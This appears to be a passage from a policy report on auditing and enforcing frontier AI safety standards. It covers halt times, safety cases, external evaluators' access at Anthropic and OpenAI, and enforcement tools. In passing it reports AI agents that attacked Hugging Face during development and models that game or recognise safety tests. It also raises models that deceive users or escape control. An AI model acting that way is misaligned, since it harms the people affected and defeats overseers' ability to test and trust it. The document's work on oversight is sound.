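The sponsors of all three state laws have since also urged the labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published in September, they stressed that the framework should not replace government action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They want the labs to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race to build more capable systems, which would require first defining progress on safety.

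OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a job is easy to check, because an auditor could order a halt without warning and time it. A common standard would need to state who may give the order, because if only the chief executive can, the time it takes to persuade them matters more than the speed of the system.

Before resuming work, the developer should have to explain the failure, show that it has fixed the cause and pass tests it hasn't seen. Repeating the original test isn't enough, because a model that narrowly failed may pass the second time by luck, as the 37% chance in the password example suggests. Alaga and Schuett also propose a stricter threshold for restarting, which would add a margin.

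### The form of the evidence

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model won't enable a novice to make a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check. The developer might argue that a filter blocks dangerous requests, that users can't get round the filter, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. Test results or other evidence would support each part.

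This structure makes weak points easier to find than a long list of test scores, but it can also make an argument look stronger than it is. If the conclusion needs all three parts, the parts are independent, and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 86% sure of the conclusion (0.95³). A standard could require developers to give their confidence in each step as well as in the conclusion.

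The EU code requires a similar document, called a Model Report. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how it decided to proceed, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also list the conditions under which its justification would fail. This is perhaps the code's best idea, because auditors then know what to watch for after release. For example, if a safety case depends on the model being unable to browse the internet, the developer has to revisit the case before adding a browser.

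In California, the public sees summaries, and a developer may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a complete account of how a filter works would help people defeat it, but the reviewers who judge the safety case would need to see everything.

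Neither text specifies how strong the argument must be. Courts can require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and engineers can require equipment to withstand five times its working pressure. AI has no equivalent threshold, and Lifland's advice against basing the pace of development on safety cases for now reflects this. Until there is one, drafters could at least list arguments that reviewers should not accept, such as the claim that a model is safe because it passed tests it could recognise as tests.

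### How the standard changes

A standard for frontier models will need frequent revision, and the companies' own policies show that revisions can happen at different times. Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the safety policies in force that November at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The five versions dated from five different months between April and September. Anthropic has issued several more since.

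Under the EU code, developers review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or a change in their methods warrants it. They generally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, and publish or file a log of what changed. California requires a yearly review, and a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

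These rules make changes visible but don't prevent a developer from weakening a threshold just before its model crosses it. A common standard could prevent this by applying a weaker threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Stricter rules could take effect sooner, with an emergency procedure for urgent dangers. Announcing changes 30 days before an open meeting, as NIH does, would give outsiders a chance to object.

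Frequent revision is also the best answer to people who prefer flexible wording because AI changes so quickly. A fixed number can become obsolete, as the 10²⁶ limit has, but people can see that it's wrong and replace it. If a standard only requires "appropriate" measures, a developer can claim for years to have taken them without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

### How long a standard takes to write

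The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was published nine months after the Commission appointed its chairs, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They took comments on a second draft until mid-January 2025, issued a third in March and finished on 10 July, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. The drafters still felt rushed, and admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on refining the commitments rather than on making the parts fit together.

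More delay follows once the text is written. Almost 13 months passed between publication of the code and the start of enforcement. Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but developers there won't need a framework until almost 18 months later.

Formal standards bodies are slower still. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their April 2025 deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until that October. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Its members, from many countries, have to reach consensus, which helps a standard last but is poorly suited to models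 that developers replace every few months.

Most of the proposed pauses are much shorter than the time it takes to write a standard. The EU code took about nine months to write. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have covered between about a fifth and a third of that time, and the six months proposed in the 2023 letter would have covered two-thirds. The International Organization for Standardization would need a pause of about three years to write a standard from scratch.

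Drafters could start from the EU code, which provides a structure for most of a common standard, including who tests, what they need and when they report. The code mainly lacks common thresholds, pass marks and rules for resuming work. A group that had agreed on the structure beforehand could use a pause to fill in provisional numbers and try them on real models. At the code's pace of 20 business days for an evaluation, a 60-day pause would allow two rounds of testing and a 90-day pause would allow three.

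## Auditing the developers and enforcing the standard

Even when a standard has clear pass marks, it needs an outsider to check whether a developer met them. The six companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors' credibility depends on who chooses and pays them, what they are allowed to see, who can edit their reports, and what happens after a bad finding.

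In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Economists have compared this arrangement with an alternative in a randomised trial, though the auditors inspected factories rather than AI developers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtiest plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them all.

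Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, they made four changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
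3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The colleges secretly repeated some of these auditors' readings too, and found that 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones.

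Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms. About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

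The trial can't show which change mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is well paid but never checked can keep the fee and also take a bribe, while one who is checked but still chosen by the plant can win business by being lenient. The repeat visits covered only a fifth of the readings but were probably still a strong deterrent, because an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a college would repeat at least one.

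AI developers could copy much of this system. They could pay into a central fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could hire the auditors. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier with a model than with a factory, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. The fund could choose auditors by skill instead, as long as the developer had no say. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries. AI also lacks two things that Gujarat had: a legal limit on what the auditors measured and a regulator that could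 shut a plant down.

### The American reform of 2002

Until 2002 the firms that audited American companies' accounts largely regulated themselves, partly by reviewing one another's work. That changed after the energy company Enron collapsed, having hidden its debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

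Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects and investigates those firms, and can fine them. It is legally a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

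Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now make the hire. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress refused. The reform therefore added something like Gujarat's repeat visits, but not its random assignment or central fund. Duflo and colleagues wrote 11 years later that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

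SAFA would do part of the accounting board's job by deciding what qualifications an AI auditor needs. But three of the companies those auditors would examine are designing SAFA, whereas the SEC appoints the accounting board.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The non-profit METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, on terms that have gradually improved. In September 2026 it summarised its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

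Another review came out in October under terms agreed earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but that Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) has also published criticism, finding in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

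A company's veto influences a reviewer who knows about it, even if the company never uses it. Anthropic gave up its veto on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

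Evaluators who work inside the company can see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before release couldn't have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so much earlier in development. Evaluators on site can also check whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

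Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, but they generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that some of those employees also use.

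These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its findings still have some value. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, and it had already published an unwelcome conclusion about the company.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give much narrower access than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

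| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people on site, with internal tools | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
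| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | One report, on released models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | Results of its assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Confidential information | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

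Transluce's terms leave the largest gap. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results, even if they find that the model deceives its users. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind the company, will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

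Another restriction is that Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

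An engineer who knows of a problem may never get to tell an evaluator about it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

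Goodfire is closest to a contractor. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that mainly helps a developer's researchers shouldn't count as that developer's auditor.

### METR's November assessment as a test case

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best evidence so far of what a well-placed evaluator can achieve. The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access, and ended on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That staffing comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. A nuclear plant inspection by a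 20-person team takes at least five weeks, so it can use more than three times as much work.

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat the tests itself the way the engineering colleges had in Gujarat.

Most of the METR team endorsed the estimate that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, with substantial uncertainty.

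Those numbers are public, but METR found other evidence more persuasive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Someone outside the company with only the index can't rule out a speedup of 1.1, which would be of little concern. To accept a figure near 2, they have to trust METR's reading of documents they can't see.

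Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the company also decides which details count as such methods. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. A second evaluator could read the full evidence under the same secrecy rules and publish only whether it supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

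METR also compared the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its own policy. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

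In Gujarat, many of the false readings were also just below the limit. Nobody has shown that Anthropic falsified anything, and the company gave METR the document that revealed the difference. But a company that writes its own report has a reason to describe an uncertain result as falling on the convenient side of a threshold, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without seeing the private version.

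METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came about three months after the report. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic's models improved as much in those three months as they used to in six.

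METR couldn't require Anthropic to respond. Five days later the company told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its own forecasts. METR's access and right to publish were enough to correct the public record, but they would have achieved much less if METR had found a dangerous model that Anthropic wanted to keep using.

### Who counts as an auditor

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the September accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if the accord required accredited auditors. Her description of the gap is accurate, but her suggested remedies warrant more caution. A strict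 accreditation rule could favour established audit firms over METR or Apollo Research, which know much more about how models misbehave.

Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a harder case because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which gives it a commercial interest in the success of the models it evaluates. Desai describes another conflict of interest, in which a firm helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. The 2002 reform restricted this double role in accounting, and an AI standard could do the same.

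Personal conflicts will be harder to avoid because the field is so small. Ziosi and others' report on California's law lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out in November 2026, one had joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. OpenAI's protocols include a cooling-off period, and a common standard could set one for every auditor, perhaps of a year. Auditors would then need salaries high enough to make them want to stay.

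### Whether there is enough to audit

Some people who want more outside scrutiny, including Cotra of METR, think it is too early to talk about auditing. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a company's tests may have learned to game them.

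She is right about the hardest questions. No auditor can currently certify that a frontier model is safe, and a certificate that appeared to show this might be worse than none. But auditors can already check many simpler facts, such as when staff first used a new model to help train another, whether the company reported every attempt at a test, and whether it can halt a job in 35 seconds.

A sensible audit report would state whether the developer had met each requirement, and separately give the auditor's opinion on the danger, with the evidence and the uncertainty. Otherwise AI audits could achieve as little as the chemical industry's certificates did.

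### A government tester that may answer to the White House

A government body could avoid some of these conflicts because it has no client to please. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, is the obvious candidate. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story about worries over the centre's independence.

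Informal reporting gives the White House an opportunity to change test results, though it doesn't prove that anyone has done so. The White House also has political interests in these companies. An official could press CAISSI to pass a friendly company's model or delay a critic's, and outsiders would struggle to tell either decision from an honest technical judgement.

CAISSI could protect itself by publishing the pass marks for its tests in advance and the results by a fixed date. It could also keep a public log of its contacts with the White House about any model under review. A law giving CAISSI's director a fixed term would also help.

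### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to give them information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

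The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is confidential. Companies need to punish employees who leak secrets, and an employee can mishandle information while doing legitimate safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dispute could discourage employees from speaking to auditors, because people who aren't sure what they're allowed to disclose will probably say less.

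California's law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate, but it doesn't list private auditors. A common standard could fill this gap by requiring each developer to state in writing that any employee may answer an auditor's questions without permission. If a developer later wanted to discipline someone over such a conversation, an outside panel could first review the evidence in private.

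### Ranking the means of enforcement

In the earlier example, deterring a breach worth $567 million required a penalty of at least $630 million. The ranking below starts with the enforcement methods that could most deter a leading developer if set up well. It also gives more weight to methods that can cover a model used only inside the company.

| Rank | Means | What it needs | Does it exist in December 2026? |
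|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensing | A law, and an agency that can judge a model before the developer uses it | Not in the United States |
| 2 | State law | Precise duties, and fines that grow with revenue | Yes in California, with small fines |
| 3 | Purchasing rules | Large customers that buy only certified models | No common certificate exists to require |
| 4 | Liability | A victim who can trace the harm, and a developer that can pay for it | Yes, through ordinary lawsuits |
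| 5 | Insurance | A legal duty to hold cover, and insurers that can estimate the risk | Only in an early form |
| 6 | Loss of membership | A body that developers can't do without | No, since SAFA hasn't opened |
| 7 | Publicity | Auditors who are free to publish | Yes |

**Licensing** comes first because it can prevent harm instead of punishing it afterwards. A developer without a licence couldn't train or use a model above a threshold, however much money it expected to make. The licensing agency would need staff who could judge the evidence, and courts would need the power to overrule the agency's decisions. Without those safeguards, licensing could be as arbitrary as the June freeze of Anthropic's models.

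**State law** already applies, but the fines are tiny. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. State legislators could instead set the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, as the EU's AI Act does, without changing the rest of their laws. If Anthropic's annual revenue were $68 billion, four times its third-quarter figure, the maximum would be about $2 billion. That would deter the $567 million breach if the chance of being fined was above 28%.

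**Purchasing rules** could enforce the standard without a new regulator. The US government already requires cloud computing services to pass a security review before federal agencies can use them, and it could require the same of AI models. If customers who provide 5% of Anthropic's revenue bought only certified models, losing the certificate for three months would cost the company about $850 million in sales. But this threat wouldn't apply to a model the company never sells, and customers might hesitate to give up a product their staff use every day.

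**Liability** becomes stronger once a common standard exists, because a court can use the standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But people can sue only after someone has been hurt, and liability works best for harms that are large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the company to pay. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a disaster that kills millions than for one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

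**Insurance** would make developers pay some of that cost before an accident. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at 0.1% for a careful company and 0.5% for a careless one. Fair premiums would be $10 million and $50 million a year. The $40 million difference would pay for some useful precautions, but it wouldn't stop a company that expected to gain $567 million by cheating. Insurers could do more by refusing cover, if the law required developers to have it. The market is only beginning to develop the necessary checks. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

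**Loss of SAFA membership**, unlike expulsion from FINRA, would cause a developer only some embarrassment unless buyers, insurers or a legislature had made membership valuable. SAFA's founders could make this penalty more useful by arranging for them to do so before deciding on the penalties.

**Publicity** is the weakest enforcement tool, but it is the one auditors have now, and METR used it to some effect in November. It works better when the developer can't ignore the finding. Every auditor's contract could require the developer to publish a reply within 30 days, stating what it will change and by when. The auditor would then check whether the developer made those changes and publish the result.
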